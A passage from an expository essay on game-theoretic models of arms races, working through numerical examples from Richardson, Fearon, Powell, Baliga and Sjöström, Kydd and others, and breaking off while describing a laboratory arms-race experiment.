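This is the reaction line of the main example in Richardson's equations, *x* = ½*y* + 1.5, but now it follows from a choice. B's line is its mirror image, and the two sides settle at 3 each, Richardson's rest point. The losses show what they think of it:

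| Arms held by A and B | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 and 0 | 2.25 | 10.125 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Each government loses 9 at the armed equilibrium and would lose only 4.5 if neither had arms. Neither is ahead in either case, so arming to 3 units gives neither an advantage. But mutual disarmament does not last, because from zero A can halve its loss by arming alone to 1.5. B's best reply is then 2.25, A's reply to that is 2.625, and so on toward 3. Once there, a government that cuts one unit alone raises its loss from 9 to 10, although both would gain if they cut together. This is a strategic trap, which arises even though neither government has made a mistake and each knows exactly what the other has and wants. In a single round of this game, arms fall only if the loss itself changes. If the burden counted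 double, each would settle at 1.5, and if each wanted a margin of only 1, each would settle at 1.

Building takes time, so suppose that A closes the distance between what it has and what it wants at a speed of 2. Then:

dx/dt = 2[(y + 3)/2 − x] = y − 2x + 3

This is Richardson's equation for the main example, so a government that calculates its best reply but moves towards it gradually can follow the same path as one that "did not stop to think".

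### Reaction lines from deterrence

A government can have a reaction line like this without wanting superiority. In *Some simple models of arms races*, Intriligator (1964) drew reaction curves that give a country's best weapons stock for each level of its opponent's, and put Richardson's model in that form. Suppose A wants only to deter an attack, by having enough missiles left after a first strike to retaliate. If each of B's missiles would destroy half of one of A's on average, and A needs 1.5 units left after the strike, then A wants *x* = ½*y* + 1.5. If B reasons the same way, both again settle at 3.

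In this case, however, a joint cut may not make both sides better off. If both cut to 2, a strike would leave the victim with 1 unit, too few to retaliate as planned. Governments that want to be able to retaliate might therefore refuse a joint cut that governments seeking a margin would welcome.

The slope of the line is now the number of missiles that one attacking missile destroys. If that number is above 1 for both sides, both arsenals grow without limit. Missiles with several accurate warheads could have this effect, even if both governments only want to deter an attack.

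Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, modelled how plans for nuclear war shape military budgets. In their model, military planners choose whether to fire at the enemy's missiles or its cities. Missiles take time to arrive and attackers cannot tell which silos the enemy has already emptied, so as the war goes on, a shot at a silo is more and more likely to hit an empty one. An attacker who aims at both kinds of target therefore fires at missiles first, then switches to cities for the rest of the war. The planners tell the political leaders how well the best plan would turn out for each pair of arsenals. The leaders weigh this against their people's consumption, in future years as well as the present one, when they divide national output between consumption, upkeep of existing weapons and new weapons.

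Brito and Intriligator proved that an equilibrium exists under these assumptions. Weapon stocks also have a ceiling, which Richardson's equations lacked, because no government lets the upkeep of its weapons absorb all of its output. The equilibrium is stable if both governments are myopic, meaning that each responds to the rival's present stock without predicting how it will change. Brito and Intriligator warned that its stability is "in question" if governments instead use current stocks and rates of building to predict future stocks.

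Prediction can make the main example unstable. Suppose each government responds to the arms it expects its rival to hold *T* time units from now if the present rate of building continues, so that it reacts to y + T(dy/dt) instead of *y*. If *T* is less than 1, the two sides' total still approaches 6, faster than before. If *T* is more than 1, any departure from 6 grows. Each side's building raises the other's forecast, which makes the other build faster, and when *T* is more than 1 this response is larger than the change that caused it.

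But extrapolation is a crude kind of foresight, and a better kind could lower arms. If A knows that B will always move to its own best reply, A does best to hold 1.8, and B responds by holding 2.4. A's loss falls from 9 to 8.1, and B's falls to 5.76. A gains from cutting its arms unilaterally because B cuts in response. But once B is at 2.4, A would do better still by quietly building to 2.7, so the lower levels last only if A is unable to do this or patient enough to resist.

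Smith describes a later argument by Brito and Intriligator (1999) about weapons with increasing returns, where each additional unit adds more capability than the one before. There can then be several equilibria, and arms control might move rivals from a high one to a low one without changing their aims. Brito and Intriligator had earlier argued that some arms races can lead to peace and some disarming races to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a 1986 critique, traces this result to questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack or be deterred from one, and about what a nuclear war would be like. The surviving-missile example makes Brito and Intriligator's claim plausible for some cuts, but the claim depends heavily on how many surviving missiles each government thinks it needs.

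### Restraint when the choice is repeated

So far, neither side has had to consider how the other might respond later. Now suppose that A and B, with the original losses, choose their arms again in each round, for an indefinite number of rounds. Each counts a loss in the next round as δ times as important as the same loss now. The discount factor δ is near 0 for a government that cares only about the present and near 1 for a very patient one. They agree to hold no arms, and each plans to hold 3 units permanently if it sees the other arming. The threat is credible because 3 is the best reply to 3.

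A government that cheats holds 1.5 units and loses 2.25 in that round instead of 4.5. In every later round it loses 9 instead of 4.5. It therefore saves 2.25 once and pays an extra 4.5 in each round afterwards, and the extra payments are worth 4.5δ/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint holds if:

4.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.25

So δ must be at least 1/3. A much milder threat works on slightly more patient governments. If the punishment is a single round at 3 units each, followed by a return to restraint, the extra cost is 4.5δ, and δ must be at least 1/2. The milder threat is useful if inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, because a permanent punishment for an imaginary offence would lock both governments into arming.

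The calculation assumes that the other side sees the cheating after one round. If detection takes three rounds, the cheat gains in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1/3. The discount factor must then be at least about 0.69. If detection takes ten rounds, it must be at least about 0.90. For a government with a discount factor of 0.8, an agreement holds if cheating is detected within four rounds, but not if detection takes five. Faster detection can therefore sustain agreements between less patient governments, which is one reason why arms-control treaties so often include inspections.

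Patience and detection can make an agreement sustainable without changing the payoffs in any round. They do not guarantee one, because holding 3 units in every round is still an equilibrium, so repetition has turned the game into a stag hunt. Suppose A is choosing between keeping the agreement as described above and holding 3 units from the start, and thinks B will keep the agreement with probability *p*. If δ is 0.5, keeping it is better for A when *p* is above two-thirds. If δ is 0.9, *p* needs to be only about 0.18, because one bad round matters little to a patient government compared with the chance of many good ones.

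### Weapons that accumulate and can be used

In the repeated game, a state that is cheated always survives to punish the cheat, but in a real arms race it might lose a war first. Fearon's 2011 draft therefore models states that can build arms in successive periods, keep what they have built, and attack at any time. He was surprised to find that no existing model had all three features.

In the simplest version, each state receives resources *v* in every period and can spend *c* of them to add one unit to its stock. Weapons last for ever and cost nothing to keep. After seeing what the other has built, each state decides whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times the defender's arms and loses otherwise, so a large *m* means the offence-defence balance favours the defender. The winner receives v(1 + β) in every later period, where β measures what the conquest is worth after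 the costs of fighting, and the loser receives nothing.

Suppose each side holds *a* units. Neither can win at once, but one of them might build another unit while the other builds nothing, and then attack. Arms-control writers call this a break-out. It fails if a + 1 < ma, which is the same as:

a > 1/(m − 1)

From zero, both states build in every period until they reach the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1). Then they stop. The last column gives the long-run cost to each state when *v* is 1, *c* is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9:

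| Arms an attacker needs, compared with the defender's | 1/(m − 1) | Each side stops at | Force ratio after a break-out | Share of resources lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.5 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 5% |
| 2 times | 1 | 2 | 3 to 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 times | 2 | 3 | 4 to 3 | 14% |
| 1.1 times | 10 | 11 | 12 to 11 | 34% |

As *m* nears 1, the stopping point rises without limit. At exactly 1, both states build in every period forever and never attack. The race runs away even though neither state misperceives the other or overreacts. Each unit is worth buying because a state that skipped it would lose everything.

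This gives Jervis's argument about the offence-defence balance an exact form and also shows that the effect is very uneven. When the required ratio falls from three-to-one to two-to-one, each side needs one more unit, but when it falls from 1.5 to 1.1, each needs eight more. The number also depends on detection. If a state could add *j* units before its rival noticed, each side would need more than j/(m − 1) units by the same reasoning. At *m* = 1.5, a three-unit head start would raise the number each side needs from more than 2 to more than 6.

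All of this depends on some desire for conquest. If the gain from conquering an unarmed neighbour is smaller than the cost of building the necessary weapon, neither state arms. Two states known to seek only security would have no reason to arm, which supports Schweller's view that greedy states create the dilemma.

The armed equilibrium also depends on neither state falling behind during the buildup. With *m* at 1.5, a state that fails to build in any of the first three periods faces certain attack or coercion. A one-unit gap matters less as arsenals grow. A race that began at 1 to 0 or 2 to 1 would very probably end in war, while one that began at 3 to 2 would probably end with 3 units on each side, because the weaker side would almost certainly catch up.

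### When states fight instead of building

A state that expects a long build-up may prefer not to start. In the simplest version of the model, both states race to the stable level without war if:

δv > c(1 − δᵃ)

where *a* is now the number of units at which both would stop. The right side is the average cost of the build-up, and the left side is what a state loses by refusing to build and being conquered. If one unit takes 90% of a state's resources and the discount factor is 0.8, the two sides race to 3 units when *m* is 1.5. When *m* is 1.1 they would need 11 units each, which is too expensive. There is then an equilibrium in which one state builds in the first period, the other does not, and the builder conquers it.

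It is more realistic to let arms change the odds of victory instead of deciding it. A war between equals is then an even gamble, and two states may take it to avoid the cost of arming. Fearon shows that both build once and at least one attacks immediately if:

c(1 − δᵃ⁻¹) > v(1 − β)/2

The left side is the cost of the rest of the build-up, and the right side is what a state gives up by fighting at even odds when it could have had peace at little expense. In his numerical example *v* is 1, *c* is 0.5, β is 0.8 and δ is 0.9, so the right side is 0.1. If the odds of victory equal the ratio of forces, the stable level is 3 units. The left side is then 0.095, just below the right, and both states build up in peace. If the odds equal the square of that ratio, so that a small lead is worth more, the stable level rises to 6. The left side is then about 0.2, well above the right, and they fight at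 the outset. States that already held 4 or 5 units each would build up to 6 without fighting, because they have already paid for most of the build-up.

Offensive advantage and greed both make immediate war more likely because they lengthen the build-up, and greed also makes victory more attractive. Greater patience has no clear effect, and neither do cheaper weapons, since each unit costs less but states need more of them. Bargaining would not help such states once they are near the start of a costly race. Both would accept the existing division of territory if neither had to arm, but neither can trust the other to respect that division without arms to protect it. The danger comes from expecting the race, while the build-up itself is expensive but safe when it happens between equals.

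States may arm even when they know each other's aims. Suppose one state is greedy, the other wants only security, and both know this. If the security seeker were certain to arm, the greedy state would save its money. But if the greedy state were certain not to arm, the security seeker would save its money too, and the greedy state would then want to arm. Neither state's choice can therefore be certain, and each arms with some probability. Fearon takes these probabilities to reflect small differences between leaders that outsiders cannot see, not leaders choosing at random.

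The risk of war from this is usually small. In one of his examples, the security seeker arms and the greedy state gives up 98.6% of the time without any further building, and war follows in about 0.2% of cases. If both build in the first round, the chance of war rises to 2.5%. In another example that chance is 46%, although the chance of war from the start is still only about 1.5%. These figures come from short races in which two units each were enough for stability, so they are a poor guide to the danger of long races.

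### What arms control can do in such a race

In the repeated game, patient states can agree to have no arms at all, but in Fearon's draft no level of arms below the stopping point is an equilibrium, however patient the states are. A state that cheated would use its one-period lead to win. The threat to rearm would not deter cheating, because the state that was cheated, Fearon's "sucker", may be "permanently disadvantaged".

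The disagreement is about whether a state that cheats can gain a decisive lead before its victim can respond. A conventional army facing a well-fortified neighbour rarely could, so the repeated game seems the better guide there. The draft is more accurate for a state with a handful of nuclear weapons facing one with none. But it overstates the problem of small-scale cheating, because in its simplest version the attacker is certain to win once it crosses the threshold.

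Even in the draft, arms control has two uses. The first is to coordinate cuts. Suppose that weapons are costly to keep, and that both states hold 4 units when a change in technology or in their aims makes 3 sufficient. Neither can safely cut alone, because at 4 to 3 the better-armed state would attack. A coordinated cut to 3 each is safe, and both prefer it. The second use is to arrange monitoring, which shortens the time in which a state can break out and so lowers the level at which both can safely stop.

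### When the cost of deterrence makes war attractive

A state has to pay for its weapons' crews, fuel and repairs every year, but it no longer needs the weapons if it wins a war against its only rival. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, includes these costs in a model of states that choose arms and decide whether to attack in successive periods. Arming to deter makes the status quo worth less to the state that arms, so that state becomes harder to deter. Its rival then has to arm more, which makes the status quo worth less to the rival too.

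Some simple numbers show how the loop works. Each state has 1 unit of resources a year and spends *a* of it on arms, so peace is worth 1 − *a* a year. A state planning an attack spends everything on arms for one year, a cost that a very patient government can ignore. A unit of attacking arms counts for as much as *r* units of defending arms, so the attacker wins with probability r/(r + a). The winner has 1.2 a year from then on, with no more need for arms, and the loser has nothing. Peace holds if:

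1 − a ≥ 1.2r/(r + a)

When *r* = 0.4, spending 0.08 on arms would be enough to deter if peace were worth a full unit whatever the states spent. But a state that spends 0.08 has only 0.92 to lose, so deterring it takes 0.12. A state that spends 0.12 has still less to lose, and deterring it takes almost 0.15. The required spending settles at 0.2, two and a half times the first figure. When *r* = 0.5, it never settles. No amount of arms makes peace better than a gamble on war, so the states fight.

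The level that does deter depends strongly on the offence-defence balance:

| Value of one attacking unit in defending units (*r*) | Least arms that keep the peace | Most arms that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% of resources | 60% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | None | None |

There is an upper limit because a peace that consumes most of a state's resources is hardly worth keeping. States between the limits would prefer to be at the lower one, so they can be trapped with excess arms that they could shed by coordinating. Coordination cannot take them below the lower limit, because one of them would then attack. Better expectations about the other side can remove the excess, but only a change in technology, geography or the value of conquest can move the lower limit.

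The 2018 model differs from the standard account of the security dilemma in two ways. States know each other's territorial ambitions, so reassurance would not help, and arms are useful even without war because they influence how states settle disputes. The economists Garfinkel and Syropoulos list bargaining leverage and deterrence as two separate reasons to arm without fighting. A state may therefore keep more arms than it needs for safety because the extra ones bring it better terms in disputes. Two such states can still limit the competition if neither is tempted to attack.

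### Armies that have to be paid for again

The band between too few arms and too many goes back to Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993). In its model, states repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and decide whether to attack, with no final round. Arms do not accumulate, so they are more like the number of soldiers on this year's payroll than a stock of missiles, and there is no arms race in the usual sense. Powell found conditions under which neither state attacks, and showed that one pair of peaceful outcomes is better for both states than any other.

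In his model the states take turns, and each sees the other's forces and responds before the other can change them. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, let both states choose at the same time, and lasting peace disappears for a wide range of war costs. They explain why in their 2007 working paper. If both states always had equal forces and never fought, one could save money by trimming its army slightly, and the other would not attack over such a small difference because war is costly. Equal forces therefore cannot last, and neither can any other predictable pair of force levels.

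The states end up choosing unpredictably among three kinds of force. Doves arm lightly, never attack and are sometimes attacked. Hawks arm heavily, sometimes attack and are never attacked. Deterrents have a middling force that is wasteful against a dove but enough to keep a hawk from attacking. War breaks out when a hawk meets a dove, so it may or may not happen in any given period. If war is extremely costly, the states stay at peace, and if it costs very little, they fight at once to avoid paying for arms later.

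Jackson and Morelli (2007) conclude that the order of moves is decisive, and that war is inevitable if some part of one country's forces is not fixed when the other responds, but this does not hold in general. In Fearon's draft, both states build at the same moment, and equal states still reach a permanent peace. This is apparently because weapons in his model cost nothing to keep once built, so a state at the stable level saves nothing by reducing its arsenal. Powell's and Jackson and Morelli's results are therefore better guides to armies of soldiers, and Fearon's draft is a better guide to weapons that are costly to build and cheap to keep, though most real forces include both.

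The models also differ on what happens when arms matter more for victory. Jackson and Morelli find that wars become rarer, because states more often choose forces that offset each other. In the draft, the stable level of arms rises and immediate war becomes more attractive. So models that assume states calculate do not support a general rule that more decisive weapons make war likelier.

### Does an offensive advantage always mean more arms?

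If the states remain at peace, greater offensive advantage means more arms in both of Fearon's models. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) extends the 2018 model to include war, and the relation can reverse when states are fighting. Extra arms improve a state's chance of winning most when attack and defence are evenly matched. If the attacker has a great advantage, who attacks matters more than who has the larger army, so states at war spend less on arms as the advantage grows. Wars also end sooner, because they are less likely to become stalemates.

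They conclude that states do best when defence has a large advantage, worst when neither attack nor defence has much of one, and somewhat better when attack is very strong. In the last case war is likely, but it is short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. Their examples are the unification of China in 221 BC and of Japan around 1600, each of which ended a long period of war among small states after new military methods made conquest easier.

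This result concerns the average payoff of a state that does not yet know whether it will win. The loser gets nothing from the peace that follows, so the average would not reassure a government that expected to lose. The argument also assumes a world with only two states, or a conqueror who defeats everyone, since a winner with other rivals must go on arming. Bressler and colleagues advise caution because leaders have often overestimated the attacker's advantage. Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980, for example, expected quick victories but ended up in long wars of attrition.

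## How uncertainty about motives produces arms races

In most of the models so far, governments know what their rivals want and arm because the payoffs reward it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three kinds of doubt that can also lead to conflict. Mistrust is doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities, misperception is an imperfect view of what the rival has done, and misunderstanding is doubt about what the rival believes. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model shows that mistrust alone can make two governments arm when both would rather have no new weapons but neither is sure the other feels the same.

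### How fear spreads

In this model, A and B each decide once, at the same moment, whether to build a new weapon. Building costs a government *c*, and only that government knows its own *c*. The cost includes whatever else the leader could have done with the money, minus any prestige or political support that the weapon brings. A government that builds alone gains μ, and one that is caught without the weapon loses *d*. If μ is 0.05, *d* is 1.2 and costs lie between 0 and 1, A's payoffs are:

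| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0 | −1.2 |
| **A arms** | 0.05 − *c* | −*c* |

A government with a cost below 0.05 arms whatever its rival does. Any other government prefers to do what its rival does, as in a stag hunt. If A thinks B will arm with probability *p*, holding back is worth −1.2*p* and arming is worth 0.05(1 − *p*) − *c*, so A arms when:

c < 0.05 + 1.15p

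Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 5% of governments have a cost below 0.05. A knows that B will arm with a probability of at least 5%, because B may be a government that always arms. A will therefore arm if its cost is below 0.1075. B reasons in the same way, so A must now expect B to arm with a probability of at least 10.75%, which raises A's threshold for arming to about 0.174. The threshold then rises to 0.25, 0.34 and 0.44, and after nine steps it passes 1, so every government arms. All of this reasoning happens before either government has built anything.

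Both governments arm even though every government would prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming and there is a 90% chance that neither is one that always arms. Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. Here both governments fully understand the spiral, and each arms because it knows the other understands it too.

Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for this result. Let F(*c*) be the probability that a government's cost is *c* or less, and let the highest possible cost be below *d*. The "multiplier condition" is:

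F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c

The left side is the expected loss from being caught unarmed if every government with a lower cost arms. If this loss is at least as large as the cost of arming for every government, fear of being caught unarmed leads each one to arm once those with lower costs do, so all of them arm. Baliga and Sjöström proved that mutual arming is then the only equilibrium for any μ above zero, however small. When the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some governments do not arm.

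### Why the shape of doubt matters

With evenly spread costs, F(*c*) = *c*, and the condition holds because 1.2*c* is always at least *c*. If instead F(*c*) = *c*², low costs are rarer and the condition fails. At *c* = 0.5, for example, the left side is only 0.3. Only 0.25% of governments always arm. Fear of them raises the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.0529, but this adds so few governments that the cutoff settles at about 0.053. In this equilibrium, about 0.3% of governments arm.

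Whether arming spreads to everyone depends on whether there are enough governments at each level of cost to frighten those just above it, not simply on how many always arm. If μ rises to about 0.224, the proportion that always arm is 5% again, but there is still an equilibrium in which only 11% arm. In the evenly spread case, reducing μ to 0.0025 cuts the proportion that always arm to 0.25%, yet everyone still arms.

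A rival known to be either clearly peaceful or clearly greedy is therefore less dangerous, in this respect, than one that might be anything in between. Suppose A and B are each sure that the other's cost is either 0 or 0.5. A government with a cost of 0.5 can then hold back even if there is a 39% chance that its rival always arms. When costs were spread evenly, a 5% chance was enough to make everyone arm.

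Mutual arming is still an equilibrium when F(*c*) = *c*², because a government that is certain its rival will arm does best to arm too. The tipping point is a probability of about two-thirds. If each government starts by thinking the other is more likely than that to arm, their reasoning leads to mutual arming, and otherwise it leads back to a 0.3% chance that each arms. Changing expectations is therefore enough to escape mutual arming here, but not when costs are evenly spread, because then no expectation of restraint can last.

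Changing the payoffs or the range of possible rivals also reduces arming. If better defences cut the loss from being caught unarmed from 1.2 to 0.9, only a third of governments arm in the evenly spread case. If *d* stays at 1.2 but costs spread evenly up to 1.5, a fifth of governments would never arm, and only one in seven arms. Making just one side's cost public also helps, because fear spreads only when both sides are in doubt. If everyone can see that B's cost is above 0.1075, there is an equilibrium in which B holds back, and so does A unless it is a government that always arms.

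### What talk can do

The two governments might try telling each other that they would rather not arm. Economists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody "cheap talk", and Baliga and Sjöström count arms treaties as cheap talk when no authority can enforce them. Every government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. Each therefore has a reason to send the most reassuring message, and the rival would learn nothing from it. Baliga and Sjöström proved that if governments with low costs say "Hawk" and those with high costs say "Dove", and the multiplier condition holds, everybody still arms.

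They found that a different division works, in which governments with the lowest and highest costs say "Dove" and those in between say "Hawk". If both sides say "Hawk", neither arms. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", the low-cost governments arm and the high-cost ones do not.

In the evenly spread example, with *d* at 1.2 and μ at 0.05, the governments that say "Hawk" are those with costs between about 0.21 and 0.36. The average payoffs of three governments show why each keeps to its part:

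| Cost of arming | Say "Hawk" | Say "Dove", then arm | Say "Dove", then hold back if the rival also said "Dove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **−0.085** | **−0.068** (best) | −0.267 |
| 0.3 | **−0.254** (best) | −0.268 | −0.297 |
| 0.8 | −0.678 | −0.768 | **−0.373** (best) |

The government with a cost of 0.1 mostly wants an unarmed rival, so it pretends to be a dove. The one with a cost of 0.8 finds arming so expensive that it will risk being exploited. The one with a cost of 0.3 cares most about matching its rival. Saying "Hawk" provokes most rivals, but it lets this government know exactly what the other side will do.

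These admissions help because they remove the governments through which fear would have spread. After both sides say "Dove", A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is lying and will arm. That risk leads A to arm only if A's cost of arming is below about 0.33, and no sincere dove has a cost below 0.36.

Talk cuts the chance of mutual arming from 100% to about 30% in this example. One side arms alone in 27% of cases, and neither arms in 43%. If μ is 0.001, so that one government in a thousand always arms, mutual arming falls to about 3% and mutual restraint rises to 85%. Baliga and Sjöström proved that the chance of any arming falls towards zero as governments that always arm become rarer. In this example, no equilibrium of this kind exists when such governments make up more than about 8% of the total.

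Even when such an equilibrium exists, talk makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because the two governments still arm if both ignore all messages. Peaceful governments must also accept some exploitation, since no exchange of messages can make a government that always arms reveal itself every time.

Baliga and Sjöström give a historical example of each of their three kinds of government. They describe Britain's approach to Germany in 1912 as sincerely dovish, and Hitler, who signed an accord in 1935 limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, as an insincere dove. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms agreements with it. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because a historian could fit almost any negotiation into one of the three categories afterwards.

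Talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where μ is above every possible cost, because each government arms even if its rival promises restraint. No government then has any reason to say "Hawk" to find out what its rival will do. Talk helps only if enough governments would respond to such a promise by holding back.

### Proving peaceful intentions by taking a risk

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) examines what states learn from each other's actions. In its model, states can build weapons in the first of two rounds and attack in either. Each state is either greedy or a security seeker, and either trusting or fearful. Suppose that 20% of states are greedy, 40% are fearful security seekers and 40% are trusting security seekers, and that only the trusting security seekers hold back from building. If a state builds, the probability that it is greedy rises from one-fifth to one-third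 (20/60). Its rival is right to be more afraid, even if the state built only out of fear. Kydd concluded that a build-up can make a rational rival more fearful without any psychological bias.

By the same reasoning, restraint can calm a rival. Kydd found that weak states, and those for which racing and war are especially expensive, are the most likely to hold back as a signal. The signal has to carry a moderate risk. A greedy state would copy a concession with no military importance, so it would not reassure a rival, while a concession that is too dangerous would deter even a security seeker.

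Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, made this the centre of a theory of reassurance. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the game with these payoffs:

| | Security seeker | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
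| **Both hold back** | 2 | 1 |
| **It arms alone** | 1 | 2 |
| **Both arm** | 0 | 0 |
| **It alone holds back** | −1 | −1 |

If the states play once, a security seeker holds back only if the chance that its rival is also a security seeker is at least one-half. Suppose the chance is only one-fifth, but the states play twice, with half as much at stake in the first round. A security seeker that holds back in the first round gets 1 and then 2 against another security seeker, and −0.5 and then 0 against a greedy state. This is worth 0.2 on average, compared with 0.1 for arming from the start, which gains a little from an unsuspecting rival and then leads to mutual arming. A greedy state gets 0.2 by arming immediately, and only 0.1 by holding back first and arming in the second round. Security seekers therefore hold back, greedy states arm, and each side knows which kind it is facing before the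 larger decision.

If *t* is the chance that the rival is a security seeker, and α is what is at stake in the first round as a fraction of the second, this works when:

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

At any level of trust between zero and one-half, some first round satisfies this. Kydd's 2005 book also claims, in general terms, that security seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. It argues that Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the United States in the late 1980s by taking steps that an expansionist leader would have avoided.

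But the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. When *t* is 0.2, α can be anything from 0.40 to 0.67, but when *t* is 0.05, it has to be between 0.10 and 0.11. No government could measure the stakes of a troop withdrawal that precisely, so leaders may be unable to find a suitable first step even though the formula shows that one exists. In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes found less cooperation than the model predicts.

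In the game above, restraint identifies security seekers even though four-fifths of states are greedy, while the Hawk and Dove messages work only if governments that always arm are rare. Restraint works as a signal, however, only if a smaller decision comes before the larger one, so it is unavailable when the first decision is whether to build a weapon that would settle the contest. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that fear cannot spread step by step in Kydd's 1997 model, because every state in it is either greedy or a security seeker. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm.

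### Third parties who provoke a race

Messages can also make matters worse. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, add an extremist in country A who, as everyone knows, wants A to arm and B to hold back. Unlike B, the extremist knows A's cost, but can act only by making a public statement or gesture.

The extremist gains by provoking B only if A would arm after a provocation and hold back without one. B therefore takes a provocation as proof that A is about to arm, and arms too unless it is a government that would never arm. A expects this and arms. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped start the Second Intifada.

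B becomes more nervous even when the extremist does not provoke it, because the extremist may be silent only because A is so hawkish that it needs no encouragement. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is the clue.

In one example, the costs of arming are spread evenly up to 1.5 and, without an extremist, each government arms with a probability of one in seven. If an extremist's messages influence both sides, the probability rises to about 65% for A and about 53% for B. B arms 42% of the time even when the extremist stays silent. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström proved that this influence leaves both governments worse off whatever their costs, even if they are very hawkish.

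Neither government can safely ignore an extremist's provocation on its own, because it would be left unarmed if its rival responded. An agreement to ignore provocations has the same problem as any other promise of restraint, since each side would like the other to keep it. Leaders may also lose office if they look weak. Baliga and Sjöström show that if the political reward for responding is large enough, neither side can expect the provocation to fail. A pacifist cannot calm the two sides in the same way, because everyone knows that a pacifist would call for restraint in any case.

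### What repetition does to fear

In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) repeats the 2004 game indefinitely, so that each government weighs the fear of being left behind against the fear of setting off a race. As in the earlier repeated game, each side threatens to arm permanently once either has armed, except for "pacifist" governments, for which arming costs so much that they never do it.

Suppose costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 0.05 and *d* is 0.9, so a third of governments arm in a single round. If the next round counts for 90% as much as the present one, Balsgaard's formula gives a cutoff of about 0.01. Then 1% of governments arm, and four-fifths of those that would always arm in a single round do not.

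Having more pacifist governments makes an arms race less likely in a single-round game but more likely in a repeated one. If *d* falls to 0.5, so that half of all governments are pacifists, the proportion of governments that arm falls from 33% to 9% in a single round but rises from 1% to 3% in the repeated game. A greedy government is then more likely to face a rival that will never retaliate, so the threat of retaliation restrains it less. Balsgaard concludes that a state should not promise unconditionally never to acquire nuclear weapons.

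He also offers the model as an explanation of why so few states have built such weapons. Alliances and the expense of a nuclear programme could also explain this, and the model gives no way to tell these causes apart. The model assumes, too, that each side sees at once whether the other has armed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that conflict can come in spirals, traps and cycles when rivals see each other's actions imperfectly and learn about each other only gradually.

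### Other assumptions that matter

Baliga and Sjöström assume that A cannot infer anything about B's cost of arming from its own. They argue that these costs depend on things that vary between countries, such as a leader's taste for prestige or access to nuclear expertise. But rivals also share circumstances. A new technology may make arming cheaper for both, and a government with a low cost should then suspect that its rival's is low too. Fear would probably still spread, since other theorists have shown that mutual arming can be the only equilibrium if uncertainty is great enough or costs are closely enough linked.

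The result about talk is less secure. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) built a model in which states fail to cooperate even when their misperceptions are minor, and in many situations talking first does not help. Diplomats therefore cannot rely on talks to stop a race merely because both sides are probably peaceful.

For fear to spread, being left behind must also hurt more than getting ahead helps (*d* > μ). If μ is greater, a rival's arming makes a government less inclined to arm, as in the game of chicken, where each driver wants to stay on course only if the other swerves. Uncertainty can then keep the peace, because a government that might be facing a hawk backs down. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, derive both cases from a dispute over territory. Fear drives aggression when conflict does little harm and moving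 first is a large advantage. When conflict is very harmful, governments challenge each other because they expect the other side to give way. They suggest that this is why Khrushchev was willing to assist the Cuban revolution in 1960.

The governments in the 2004 model never decide whether to go to war, so their weapons cannot deter an attack. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they cannot settle the argument between the deterrence and spiral models, because they assume from the start that the danger comes from mutual distrust. They also suggest reading the choice to arm as a choice to attack. But they warn that if striking first brings a large enough advantage, a government would attack even a rival it trusted to hold back, so talking first would be useless.

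## What people do in arms-race experiments and surveys

Game theorists work out what players would do if they cared only about their payoffs and reasoned without mistakes. Experimenters set the payoffs, control what each player knows about the other, and change one thing at a time, so they can see what people actually do. To test whether fear alone makes people arm, they can use a game in which players earn nothing from weapons.

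### Rockets that earn nothing

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, recruited 228 undergraduates at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on a "rocket", which the instructions neutrally called a token. Rockets lasted for the rest of the game. In any round a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. A striker with more rockets ruined the other player, who lost all earlier lottery earnings, 90% of later ones and the ability to strike. A striker with fewer rockets ruined only themselves, and a strike between equals ruined both.

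Players who care only about money, and know this about each other, should neither arm nor strike. A strike in the last round costs AU$1.50 and gains nothing, so nobody will strike then. That makes it pointless to buy a rocket in round 12, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn.

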